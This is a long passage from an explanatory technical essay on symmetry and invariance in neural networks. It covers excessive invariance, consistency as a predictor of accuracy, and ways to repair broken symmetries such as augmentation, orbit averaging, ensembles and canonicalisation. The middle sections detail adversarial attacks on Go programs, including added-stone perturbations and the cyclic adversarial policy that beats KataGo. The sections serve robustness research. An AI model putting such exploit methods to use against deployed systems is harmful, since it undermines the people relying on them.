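The network seems to handle shifts by measuring positions relative to a landmark. In Santos-Escriche and colleagues' examples, nearly all the attention from every point goes to a single point, and the attention layer's output has the opposite sign to the points' own features. Adding this output to the features in effect subtracts the landmark's position. For example, if two points are at 3 and 5 and the landmark is at 3, their relative positions are 0 and 2, which stay the same if everything moves by 10. The addition relies on a connection that carries each point's features around the attention layer, without which the network could not be both accurate and invariant to shifts.

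The network reduces the effect of an object's size by rescaling each point's features to a standard spread. The attention output is also much larger than the features that bypass it, so any remaining trace of size has little effect.

Rotation by any angle leaves a dot product unchanged, and subtracting a landmark cancels a shift of any distance, so a network that computes these can handle transformations that weren't in its training data. The fixed kernel in Perin and Deny's theory can't learn such a computation. But the two experiments also tested different kinds of generalisation. The transformer was trained on transformed copies of objects from every class, so its success doesn't show that it would recognise a class for which some orientations were missing from training. The networks were also tiny, and most of the evidence for the mechanism comes from observing trained networks rather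 than altering them.

### Ignoring changes that matter

A network can also be too invariant. One of the datasets that Santos-Escriche and colleagues used contains eight Tetris-like shapes of four blocks each, two of which are mirror images of each other. A network that is invariant to reflections must give these two the same label, so if all eight shapes are equally common, its accuracy can be at most 7/8, or 87.5%. A reflection test would find no violations in this network, even though its invariance causes the errors.

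Whether a change matters can depend on the question, as with mirror-image molecules. Turning a photograph doesn't affect whether it contains an elephant, but it can affect the answer to "Is the squirrel climbing up?", a question in the data that Rosenfeld and colleagues used. *RotBench* (2025) tests whether models can identify if an image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. A model that gave the same output for all four versions would be right exactly a quarter of the time. Frontier models had difficulty with the task in 2025, but this doesn't prove that they were too invariant. They may have detected the orientation without being able to name the angle.

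Training on transformed copies of the data can make a model too invariant if the transformations are too strong. *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) derives an upper limit on the expected gap between a model's error on its training data and on new data. The limit has three parts: how far the transformed data differ from the original data, how strongly the model depends on its particular training examples, and how sensitive it is to the choice of transformations. Stronger transformations can reduce the dependence on particular examples, but they allow the other two parts to grow, so moderate transformations should work best. The actual gap can be smaller than the limit, but the two moved together in the paper's experiments on small image datasets.

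Average accuracy can hide this kind of harm. Bouyahia and colleagues cite earlier work in which augmentation improved accuracy on some classes and reduced it on others.

A tester can look for excessive invariance by also making changes that *should* alter the answer. One example is reflecting the castling position described earlier, which turns a win into a draw. A program that gives both boards the same score has missed the castling move that decides the game, though a tester who forgot about castling would think the program was consistent. In Go, the tester could add or remove a single stone that determines whether a chain survives, and check that the program's estimate changes.

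### When a low violation rate is good evidence

The link between consistency and accuracy is strong on some kinds of new data and absent or reversed on others. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten ways of predicting a model's accuracy without labels, using 1,444 trained models. One of them, *neighbourhood invariance*, measures how often a model gives the same label to altered copies of an image. They ranked models by this measure and by their true accuracy, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. These are some of the results:

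| Test images | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Objects against unfamiliar backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.93 |
| Objects from unusual viewpoints (ObjectNet) | 0.88 |
| Sketches (ImageNet-S) | 0.85 |
| Satellite images from other times and regions (FMoW) | 0.30 |
| Faces of blond men, labelled by hair colour (CelebA) | 0.03 |
| Tissue samples from other hospitals (Camelyon17) | −0.51 |
| Chest X-rays from a group on which models do badly (CheXpert) | −0.79 |

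The correlation was above 0.7 on 15 of the 27 image datasets, but negative on four. On the chest X-rays, the more consistent models tended to be less accurate.

The face images suggest an explanation. Most of the blond people in the training images are women, and most of the men have dark hair, so models learn to use a person's sex as a clue to hair colour and confidently label blond men as not blond. Cropping or shifting the photograph usually leaves this clue in place, so the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. A symmetry test can reveal that a model relies on a misleading clue only if the transformation disturbs that clue. When Yu and colleagues tested subgroups of another dataset that had no such clue, the correlation was between 0.76 and 0.85.

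*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier evidence that neighbourhood invariance works on unfamiliar data where other methods fail. However, *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that any estimate based only on the tested model's own outputs becomes less reliable as the data change, because those outputs become biased. It proposes adding a second model with broader training.

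A low violation rate is therefore most informative when the test inputs resemble the new data, the transformations disturb the clues that the model might be misusing, and the model still responds to changes that matter. The source of the consistency also matters. Leela's consistency under colour swaps probably comes mostly from its input format, so it is very weak evidence of how well Leela judges positions. If a later network, trained without rotated boards, violated rotation symmetry much less often on the same positions after equally long searches, that would be better evidence that it had learned something general about how the pieces work together.

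## How opponents exploit equivalent positions in Go

The rate of symmetry violations depends on who chooses the positions, and an opponent chooses them to win. Researchers have made Go programs blunder by editing positions and by training other players to cause blunders using only legal moves. Neither method relies much on rotating or reflecting the board.

### Adding stones that shouldn't matter

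Suppose Black puts a stone deep inside territory that White has already secured. The stone achieves nothing, so White can ignore it, and the best move elsewhere stays the same. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added wasted stones like this to positions from recorded games, either one stone or one of each colour, without changing whose turn it was. It then searched for altered positions in which a program made a serious mistake despite having judged the original correctly.

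This is a metamorphic relation but not a symmetry, because no rule of Go guarantees that a particular stone is wasted. Something has to judge that. Lan and colleagues used KataGo with 800 simulations per move, which they call the examiner. Let V be the examiner's estimate of the winning chance, from 0 to 1, and v the estimate of the program under test. Let s be the original position and s′ the altered one. An attack on the program's scores succeeds if three conditions hold:

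- |V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1, so the examiner considers the positions equivalent.
- |v(s) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15, so the program was about right before the change.
- |v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ 0.5, so it is badly wrong afterwards.

If two stones are added, each must also be worthless by itself. A similar attack targets the program's choice of move. It succeeds only if the program chooses a good move on the original board but, on the altered board, a move that lowers its winning chance by at least 0.5.

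An average game yielded about 600,000 altered positions, far too many for the examiner to check. If the first and third conditions hold, the triangle inequality implies that v(s′) differs from V(s) by at least 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Checking this takes one run of the program under test and no new run of the examiner, and it eliminates more than 99% of the candidates.

In one position, Black can kill many white stones by playing at E1, and KataGo finds the move with 50 simulations. With extra stones at B19 and P1, both far from the fight, KataGo instead plays E11, which saves four black stones but gives up much more territory.

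Lan and colleagues tested four programs on 99 games. Without search, and with up to two added stones, they found a badly wrong score in 98% to 100% of the games, depending on the program, and a losing move in 92% to 97%. They then tested KataGo with search on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, had played against itself:

| Simulations per move | Wrong score, one stone | Wrong score, up to two | Losing move, one stone | Losing move, up to two |
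|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 89% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 84% | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 53% | 58% | 21% | 68% |

These percentages count games in which the attack found at least one failure, not positions. The 58% at 50 simulations is 11 of 19 games. The attack ran KataGo on an average of about 76,000 altered positions per game, or roughly 130,000 per success. Without search, it needed only about 1,000. So 50 simulations made failures far rarer, but an attacker who tested enough positions could still find them in most games.

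A search of five simulations made KataGo's moves slightly worse under the one-stone attack, possibly because the added stone makes the network give the right move such a low probability that the search never tries it.

Three amateur players checked 100 randomly chosen examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 of them, and agreed about the other 10 after more thought. They recognised every losing move that a program had chosen without search, but only 70% of those chosen with search. Searching removes the most obvious mistakes, so the remaining ones are harder for a person to see.

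### The objection about move history

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) object in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that these altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the board, and the altered record implies that KataGo itself has just chosen a pointless move. They add that an attacker who could choose the opponent's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making the opponent resign.

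Lan and colleagues' own results support the first point. They found that the programs relied too much on the last move in the record. To reduce this, they ran KataGo's network a second time on the same position with the recent moves in a different order, and averaged the two sets of move probabilities. This lowered the success rate of the one-stone attack on moves from 84% to 58% without search, and of the two-stone attack from 100% to 89%. The method resembles orbit averaging, but it averages over different histories of one board instead of different orientations.

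The blunders are still mistakes even though the record of moves is unrealistic, because the best move in Go depends on the board and not on how the players got there, apart from the rule against recreating earlier positions. But the unrealistic record does limit what we can conclude about exploitability from the experiment. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could find these positions but couldn't steer a program into them.

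### Steering KataGo into a mistake

Wang and colleagues trained an adversarial policy that has to do this steering itself. Like any other player, it can only place its own stones or pass. It trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from the games, and it learned only from its own moves. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

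Ordinary tree search uses one network to predict both players' moves, which makes sense when a program plays itself. The attacker instead uses its own network for its own moves and KataGo's network for KataGo's. The attacker started from random play, so Wang and colleagues first matched it against early, weak versions of KataGo without search. Once it won often enough, they moved it on to a stronger version, and later they gave KataGo more and more search.

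The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed when a human would have considered its position winning. But under the computer scoring rules used, the attacker's scattered stones prevented much of KataGo's area from counting as territory. On average, KataGo predicted a win by about 135 points but lost by about 86. Lan and colleagues dismissed these wins as a product of unrealistic scoring. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these rules more than under any other set, and that they had configured it to use them.

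They then programmed KataGo not to pass in such positions. The first attacker lost every game against this version, so they trained another. The new attacker's method, now known as the cyclic attack, captures a large chain, so its success doesn't depend on a quirk of scoring. It also works against KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
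| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this version of KataGo is superhuman with more than about 128 visits. The attacker used 600 visits throughout, and training it took just under 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The last row is based on only 50 games, so the 95% confidence interval for the attacker's win rate runs from about 58% to 84%. Even a 58% win rate would be remarkable against a program that takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

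In a typical game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo estimated its own winning chance at above 90% before move 10. At move 20, the attacker began placing a small square of stones that looked dead. KataGo surrounded them with stones that gradually joined into a ring. From move 74, the attacker slowly enclosed this ring from the outside. KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves until move 189, when the attacker completed the enclosure. In most games, KataGo's estimate stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

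Lan and colleagues found fewer failures in games between players of very unequal strength, perhaps because the winner was too obvious for a couple of stray stones to cause confusion. The cyclic attack, by contrast, works in lopsided positions. KataGo is so far ahead that it can safely ignore many threats, but it also ignores the threat that decides the game.

### How much search helps

More search improves KataGo's choice of moves. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the attacker, and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions.

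An attacker that trains against longer searches learns to set deeper traps. In games against the 1,600-visit version of KataGo, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. Against the ten-million-visit version, the average was 8.4 moves, so KataGo had to search further ahead to detect the threat. In five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million visits, it didn't find a move that saved the game even with a billion visits.

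### Other programs and other players

The attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games and another strong program, ELF OpenGo, in 5 of 142. Those rates are low, but even the best human players would almost never win against either program. The attacker was also at a disadvantage, because its search used KataGo's network to predict the other programs' moves.

People have done much better. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, studied the attacker's games and then used its strategy without help from a computer. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero with each using 100,000 visits. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, he won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits and 14 of 15 against the strongest program then available on KGS, an online Go server. In his one loss to that program, he captured the ring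 but was too far behind to win. He also beat the program after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a top professional would almost never lose.

Pelrine's wins indicate that the weakness covers a broad class of positions that a person can recognise. If the attack depended on an exact arrangement of stones, a person could hardly reproduce it against several programs.

In a separate DeepMind project, *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers and colleagues also exploited a program of this kind. They trained an *approximate best response*, a player that learns to beat one fixed opponent and uses that opponent's network in its search. Wang and colleagues report that this player won 90% of its games against a version of AlphaZero without search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits. They estimate that the stronger version's level was between that of a top-300 human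 player and slightly superhuman.

CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023), a plain-language account of the KataGo work, treats the two results as strong evidence that AlphaZero's general approach is vulnerable. The results make it unlikely that the vulnerability is an accident of KataGo's code. But AlphaZero and KataGo share both a training method and a broad type of network, so the comparison doesn't show which of these is responsible.

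### The attacker that loses to beginners

One of the paper's authors, a Go novice, played two games against the cyclic attacker and won both, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Wang and colleagues also let the public play it on KGS, where it was ranked at about 17 kyu, roughly a beginner's level, after more than 2,300 games.

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best professionals, and a novice beats the attacker. This result is *non-transitive*, as in rock-paper-scissors, where no choice beats every other. It shows that Wang and colleagues had not simply trained a better Go player. They contrast it with an earlier argument that non-transitivity should fade in games like Go as players become stronger.

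The win rates also give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, two perfect players who each take Black half the time both average 0. With a win rate of 97.3% against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the attacker averages 0.973 − 0.027, or about 0.95. If the attacker also took each colour equally often, KataGo's exploitability was at least that high, close to the maximum of 1. The same calculation gives 0.44 at ten million visits, with a wide margin of error. Strength ratings don't measure this exploitability, because they come from games against opponents who aren't trying to build rings.

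However, a misjudgement doesn't always lose the game. Midway through training, the attacker's win rate fell against an early, much weaker KataGo network but rose against later ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early network didn't understand the traps any better. It made more defensive moves when it was ahead, whether or not it needed to, and some of these happened to save its stones.

### Why rotation errors don't explain the attack

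KataGo has some protection against rotation errors. When it plays without search, or evaluates the current position at the start of a search, it runs its network on a random selection of the position's eight rotations and reflections. It then undoes the transformations and averages the move probabilities. Wang and colleagues describe no such averaging for positions deeper in the search.

The main attacker leaves out this averaging when it predicts KataGo's moves, because including it would take up to eight times as much computation per prediction. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that includes it, which did no better. The attack therefore doesn't seem to rely on KataGo choosing different moves when the board is in different orientations.

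That evidence is not conclusive by itself, because averaging over only some of the eight versions can leave part of the violation. But even averaging over all eight at every position in the search could not remove an error they all share, such as estimating KataGo's chance of winning at 99% in every orientation of a lost position.

KataGo violates an equivalence that the board's eight rotations and reflections don't cover. In Go, a chain of any shape is captured when it has no liberties left, so closing a chain into a loop doesn't by itself make it safer.

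In a made-up example, Black has 24 stones around the edge of the square with opposite corners at D4 and K10. (Go boards skip the letter I, so each side is seven points long.) White fills the 25 points inside, except F7 and H7. These two holes make the inner white stones safe, because Black would have to fill both to capture them, and a black stone in either one would have no liberties. Outside the ring, White occupies every neighbouring point except C7, G11 and L7. Each of these three points has white stones on its other sides, and the outer white stones are also safe.

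The black ring has exactly three liberties and no way to gain more, so White can capture it in three moves. If the corner stone at K4 is white instead of black, the ring is open at that corner, but the other 23 black stones still form a single chain. K4 wasn't next to any of the three liberties, so the chain still has all three. White still needs three moves to capture it and ends up with the same points. A good player should therefore judge the two boards alike.

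No rotation or reflection can turn one of these boards into the other, because neither changes a stone's colour, so the boards belong to different orbits. A rotation test compares each board only with the seven others in its own orbit, so it never compares a closed ring with an open one.

Wang and colleagues made such comparisons on positions with real or realistic fights. In one hand-built pair, they swapped the colours of two neighbouring stones to open the loop. The swap didn't change the winner, the number of liberties, the safety of any stone or the best next moves, but many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the two boards very differently. They also changed the colour of one stone in a position from one of Pelrine's games. This altered the score by at most one point, but the evaluations again differed greatly. They ran the network without search, so search can't have caused the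 differences.

### Why a loop might mislead the network

KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information from a point only to the points around it. Information about distant liberties therefore has to travel along a chain one step at a time. In a forum discussion of the attack, KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that the network has learned to pass a running total from stone to stone, adding any liberties along the way.

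In the open ring, a running count of liberties moving clockwise would start at J4, next to the gap. It would rise to 1 at D7, where the chain touches the liberty at C7, then to 2 at G10 and 3 at K7. It would stop at K5, on the other side of the gap, with the correct total of 3.

In the closed ring, the total has no end point. It reaches 3 as before, continues along the bottom, returns to D7 and counts C7 again, making 4. After two full laps, it would be 6. Going round a ring of 24 stones takes 24 steps, and the network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks of layers, so a total could complete more than one lap. The network would then overestimate the chain's liberties.

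To count correctly, the network would have to track which liberties it had already counted. This is harder to learn, and Wu argues that training does little to teach it. He estimates that fewer than 0.1% of games contain a large loop that isn't already safe for some other reason. Small loops, such as a ring around a single empty point, are common, and a few layers are enough to recognise them.

Wu was over 70% confident in the general idea. He found that opening the loop corrected KataGo's judgement in many of the positions it had got wrong, even when the inner stones remained surrounded. He also tried test positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, three other programs with convolutional networks, and all three badly misjudged the loops. KataGo's predictions began to improve once a small share of its training games started from positions with loops, which fits the part of the explanation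 about rarity.

Other evidence suggests that his account is incomplete. KataGo's network receives liberty counts as part of its input, so it shouldn't need to work out the current number. It may instead misjudge how many liberties a chain will have later in a fight, but nobody has shown this. Partway through training, the attacker was also winning when KataGo played without search, by capturing large chains that mostly weren't loops. KataGo even misjudges some rings with one stone missing. The use of a convolutional network can't be the only cause either, since *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) found that a transformer-based program is also vulnerable to cyclic attacks.

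To find the source of the error, Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on closed and open versions of the same position. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 *channels* (grids of numbers, each covering the whole board) differed sharply, while earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. The same channels stood out in a comparison between this network and a later version that had trained on loops. As a control, the researchers made a similar small change to a position whose loop was already open, and these channels did not stand out.

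This is good evidence that the network processes loops differently, since the control rules out a general reaction to any changed stone. It doesn't show that the network counts liberties twice, because the tests covered only a few positions and Wang and colleagues didn't alter the channels to see whether KataGo's judgement changed. They also note that the versions trained on loops began to differ from the others before layer 26, so the error may start earlier.

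### What a rotation test could have found

A rotation test on positions from ordinary games would hardly ever have included a dangerous loop. If Wu's estimate is right, a tester who took one position from each of 10,000 games would have fewer than ten games in which such a loop appeared. Most of the positions from those few games would come from before the loop formed or after the fight was over. The tester would therefore have learned almost nothing about the cyclic attack from a low violation rate on this sample.

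Testing only positions with loops might not have helped much. If the network's error comes from information going round the loop, it should make the scores too high in all eight orientations. Wang and colleagues don't report how much KataGo's scores for these positions vary with rotation. The variation could be larger when KataGo is close to detecting the danger. In one game, its estimated winning chance fluctuated sharply between moves 248 and 272, and a change in orientation might have raised or lowered it a lot during those moves. In that case, a large gap between rotations would have been a useful warning, but it would not have shown that the loop was the cause.

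Training an opponent can reveal a broken equivalence that nobody has thought to test. Comparing closed and open loops would have exposed the error directly, but a tester would first have had to suspect that loops were a problem. Wang and colleagues say they didn't know about this weakness until their attacker found it.

Lan and colleagues' automatic search would probably have missed it too, even if they had let the search change stones in the ring itself. Their examiner was KataGo with 800 simulations, and the cyclic attack beats KataGo even at 4,096 visits. The examiner would probably score the closed ring as safe and the open one as lost. Those scores differ by more than 0.1, so the method would reject the pair as not equivalent.

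Now that the attack is known, a tester can check for this error without relying on a Go program's evaluation. The tester builds positions with closed rings, changes a stone that touches none of the ring's liberties, and uses a simple program to confirm that the remaining stones still form one chain with the same liberties. Even when the liberties match, the changed stone could affect the safety of nearby stones, so a strong player has to check for that unless the tester uses positions like the made-up ring above, where the surrounding stones are safe by construction.

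## Repairs that keep the network: augmentation, averaging and standard forms

Once a tester has traced a violation to the network, there are three ways to repair it without changing the architecture. Data augmentation adds transformed copies to the training examples. Orbit averaging runs the trained network on every symmetric version of a position and averages the answers. Canonicalisation converts each position to a standard version before the network receives it.

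| Repair | Network runs per position | Do equivalent positions get matching answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | 1 | Approximately, and mainly on positions like those in training |
| Orbit averaging | 8 in Go | Exactly |
| Canonicalisation | 1 | Exactly, unless the rule for choosing the standard version leaves a tie |

### Training on transformed boards

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how AlphaGo Zero learned Go from augmented data. In outline, the training loop works like this:

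1. The program plays against itself. For each position it stores the recent boards s, the move probabilities π that the search produced, and the eventual winner z.
2. Training draws a batch of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games.
3. Each position in the batch appears in one of its eight orientations. The same rotation or reflection applies to s and π, while z stays the same.
4. The network gives move probabilities p and a value v for the transformed board. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce (z − v)² − Σ πᵢ log pᵢ, plus a small penalty on large weights.

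This formula does not compare the network's answers for two versions of a position. The answers would agree if the network fitted both versions perfectly, but the fit is never perfect, and its errors can differ between orientations. The training positions also all come from the program's own games, so the network gets little training on unusual positions in any orientation.

Augmentation only partly covers even ordinary positions. In its three-day training run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games and trained on 700,000 batches, or about 1.4 billion boards. If the games averaged 200 moves, they contained nearly a billion positions, so training used each one about 1.5 times on average. For most positions, the network therefore trained on at most two of the eight symmetric versions. It had to learn the symmetry mainly from patterns that recurred in different games.

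DeepMind dropped augmentation from AlphaZero because it wanted a single method that would also work for chess and shogi. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues report that the program still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero at Go, by 60 games to 40. This shows that a program with enough games to learn from can become extremely strong at Go without augmentation, but not that augmentation is useless. AlphaZero trained for the same number of steps with batches twice as large, so it processed twice as many boards, and 100 games leave a wide margin of error.

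### Random and chosen rotations

A Go program can train on all eight versions of a position, but a molecule can be rotated in infinitely many ways, so a model can train on only a sample of them. In *The High Cost of Data Augmentation for Learning Equivariant Models*, Klintebäck, Ortner and Silberman (2026) work out how much asymmetry remains after training on such a sample. They study polynomial models of particles on a circle or a sphere, which are much simpler than neural networks.

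On the circle, turning all the particles by an angle α multiplies each term of the polynomial by e^(imα), where m is a whole number that depends on the term. Picture this factor as an arrow of length 1 pointing in the direction mα. Terms with m = 0 don't change, so they make up the symmetric part of the model, and the other terms are the symmetry error. If training uses T rotations, the size of this error depends on the length of the average arrow,

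(1/T) Σ e^(imαₜ)

and on how badly the best symmetric model fits the data.

Random arrows cancel only partly. The average of T random arrows typically has length 1/√T, which is 0.1 for 100 rotations and 0.01 for 10,000. Making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rotations.

With four quarter turns and m = 1, the arrows point right, up, left and down, so they cancel completely. With m = 4, they all point the same way and don't cancel. In general, n evenly spaced rotations make the fitted model exactly symmetric if its degree is at most n − 1.

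In three dimensions, the number of rotations needed for an exact result grows at least as fast as the cube of the degree. The sets that Klintebäck and colleagues list contain 43 rotations for degree 4, 300 for degree 9 and 207,576 for degree 51. Sets that are too small for the model come with no guarantee, but in the experiments they still left about a tenth of the error that random rotations did, although the paper's conclusion reports no discernible improvement.

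Whether a small remaining error matters depends on the task. In a long simulation of moving particles, a slight dependence on orientation stops the total angular momentum from staying constant, and the drift typically grows exponentially. When a chemist only wants the arrangement with the lowest energy, a small error in the model causes a similarly small error in the answer.

The exact result doesn't hold for neural networks, even in Go, where training can use the whole orbit. The polynomial fit has a single best solution, which must be symmetric if the data are. A neural network can have many equally good sets of weights. If one set overrates moves in the top right corner, another overrates moves in the top left, and a training run ends at only one of them.

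### Averaging over the orbit

Orbit averaging works for any weights. If f(x) is the network's score for a Go position x, the averaged score is

F(x) = (1/8) Σ f(gx)

with one term for each of the eight transformations g. Now replace x with hx, which could be the same position after a quarter turn. The terms become f(ghx). But applying all eight transformations to the turned board produces the same eight boards in a different order, so the average is the same. For moves, the program undoes each transformation before averaging:

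P(x) = (1/8) Σ g⁻¹p(gx)

The same reordering shows that P(hx) = hP(x), so the recommended moves turn with the board.

Averaging cannot remove an error that all eight versions share, as in the earlier Go example. It also takes eight runs of the network for each position, so a program with time for 1,600 evaluations per move could examine only 200 positions. AlphaGo Zero avoided the extra runs by evaluating each new position in one random orientation and averaging the results during the search.

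Evaluating each position in a random orientation makes the errors vary, so they tend to cancel when the search averages them. In an ordinary search, many of the errors can be in the same direction, as may have happened with Leela on rotated boards. The scores in the Go example have a standard deviation of 0.046. If 200 positions had independent errors of that size, the error in their average would be about 0.046/√200, or 0.003. But any single position can still get a poor score, and two searches of the same board can give different results.

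KataGo compromises between these two methods by averaging over a random selection of orientations. For the same eight scores, the standard deviation of that average would be 0.030 with two different orientations, 0.017 with four, and zero with all eight.

### Averaging over networks

Averaging several networks can also restore a symmetry that each of them violates. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) proves this for infinitely wide networks that start from random weights and train on every symmetry-transformed version of each example. The average of their outputs over all possible starting weights is exactly symmetric throughout training and for every input, including those unlike the training data.

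Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, showed that the networks don't need to be infinitely wide. Their argument has four steps:

1. Rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the weights the opposite way and then rotating the output. In a convolutional network, rotating the weights means rotating each filter, the small grid of weights that the network applies across the board.
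2. The usual random starting weights favour no orientation, so any set of weights is as likely as its rotated version.
3. Augmented data favour no orientation either. If training turns starting weights A into final weights B, it turns the rotated A into the rotated B.
4. Every trained network is therefore as likely as its rotated version, and their preferences for particular orientations cancel in the average.

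The argument also covers training with random transformations, as long as every transformation is equally likely. Sampling them adds errors to each network, but these errors are equally likely in every orientation, so they cancel as well. The architecture must also allow the rotated weights. A square filter meets this condition for quarter turns, but Nordenfors and Flinth give an example of a lopsided filter that does not.

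A real ensemble has a limited number of networks, so some asymmetry remains. Gerken and Kessel trained up to 10,000 networks to predict the energy of a simple magnet, a 5 by 5 grid whose energy doesn't change when the grid rotates. On inputs far from the training data, the predictions of individual networks varied by 82% of a typical energy as the grid rotated. The predictions of large ensembles of wide networks varied by about 0.8%. Averaging 10,000 independent errors would be expected to give this result, since 82%/√10,000 is 0.82%.

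Orbit averaging would have removed the variation completely with four runs of a single network. For a small group like this one, or the eight symmetries of Go, an ensemble takes a lot of computation to achieve symmetry. It makes more sense when the orbit is very large, or when an engineer already needs several networks to estimate how uncertain a prediction is.

Gerken and Kessel also trained image classifiers on rotated pictures of clothing and tested them on handwritten digits. The labels were meaningless, but a consistent classifier should still give every rotation of a digit the same one. These are the average numbers of rotations that got the same label as the original image:

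| Rotations in the orbit | One augmented network | Ensemble of 100 | Canonicalised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.41 | 3.85 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 6.73 | 7.72 | 7.45 |
| 16 | 12.77 | 15.24 | 12.41 |

Canonicalisation was perfect for quarter turns. At finer angles, rotation blurs images slightly, so two rotated copies of the same image no longer produce exactly the same standard version.

An ensemble needs a separate training run for each network. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) shows how to get a similar effect from a single run. A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution over its weights instead of one value for each. It predicts by drawing several sets of weights from the distribution and averaging their outputs. If the distribution favours no orientation at the start, and training uses every version of each example,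 then under fairly mild conditions the distribution stays symmetric throughout training. The exact average prediction is then symmetric too, and the error from using only T draws shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

The usual random starting point doesn't give a symmetric distribution, so Dong and colleagues tried several ways of creating one. The most successful, *orbit expansion*, first trains a small network and then builds one four times as wide from rotated copies of its filters. On pictures of clothing in four orientations, it raised accuracy from 79.0% to 80.0%, and the share of predictions that matched the most common answer for the same picture from 92.7% to 96.8%.

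The guarantee also depends on how training updates the weights. AdamW, a widely used method that scales each weight's update separately, doesn't preserve the symmetry. When Dong and colleagues used it, making the distribution symmetric earlier in training led to less consistent predictions.

### Choosing a standard board

Canonicalisation can give exact symmetry with one run of one network. AlphaGo Zero used a simple form of it for colours, as Leela does. Because of komi, one of AlphaGo Zero's 17 input grids still recorded the colour of the player to move.

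A chess program can treat left-right reflection in the same way. If it is White's move and neither side can castle any more, the program could reflect the board whenever White's king is on columns a to d. The network would then always receive positions with White's king on columns e to h.

For example, White might have a king on c1, a rook on d1 and pawns on a2, b2 and c2, while Black has a king on g8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White's king is on the left, so the program reflects the board. The network receives White's king on f1, rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and Black's king on b8 and pawns on a7, b7 and c7. If the network recommends moving the rook to e8, which is checkmate, the program reflects the move back, plays the rook to d8 and keeps the score unchanged.

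If the game had reached the mirror-image position instead, White's king would already be on f1, and the program would not reflect the board. The network would receive the same input in both cases, so its outputs would match. When the input includes earlier boards, the program has to reflect those too.

Stockfish's reflection rule, described earlier, is an approximate version of this.

A chessboard has eight columns, so the king is always on one half or the other. Xiangqi (Chinese chess) has nine, so a king on the middle column stays there when the board is reflected. In *NNUE Weight Symmetry*, Klamath233 asked why the weights of the xiangqi program Pikafish were asymmetric. Someone replied that Pikafish reflects a king on column f to column d but doesn't enforce the symmetry when the king is in the middle.

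A program could break such ties by looking at the next piece. The same problem arises in chess without pawns or castling, where all eight symmetries hold. Rotations and reflections can bring the king to one of ten squares: a1, b1, c1, d1, b2, c2, d2, c3, d3 or d4. But if the king lands on a1, b2, c3 or d4, reflecting the board across the a1–h8 diagonal leaves it in place, so the program has to use another piece to choose between the two positions.

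If no piece can break the tie, the board is its own mirror image. Even with canonicalisation, a network can give mirrored moves on such a board unequal probabilities, but the program can make them equal by averaging each move's probability with that of its mirror image.

### Why standard forms can make answers jump

A standard form can turn two similar positions into very different inputs. Suppose two chess positions differ only in whether White's king is on d1 or e1. Under the rule above, the program reflects the first board but not the second, so a rook on a1 appears on h1 in the first input and on a1 in the second. The network's scores for the two positions could differ a lot without violating the symmetry. The effect may be small in practice, since Stockfish's reflection caused no visible loss of strength.

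When inputs can change gradually, a tiny change can make the answer jump. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) gives the example of a rule that rotates a set of points in a plane until the first point lies on the positive horizontal axis. Suppose the first point is at (0.01, 0) and the second at (0, 1). The first is already on the axis, so nothing moves. If the first point shifts by 0.02 to (−0.01, 0), the rule rotates everything by 180 degrees and sends the second point to (0, −1), which moves one of the network's input points by 2.

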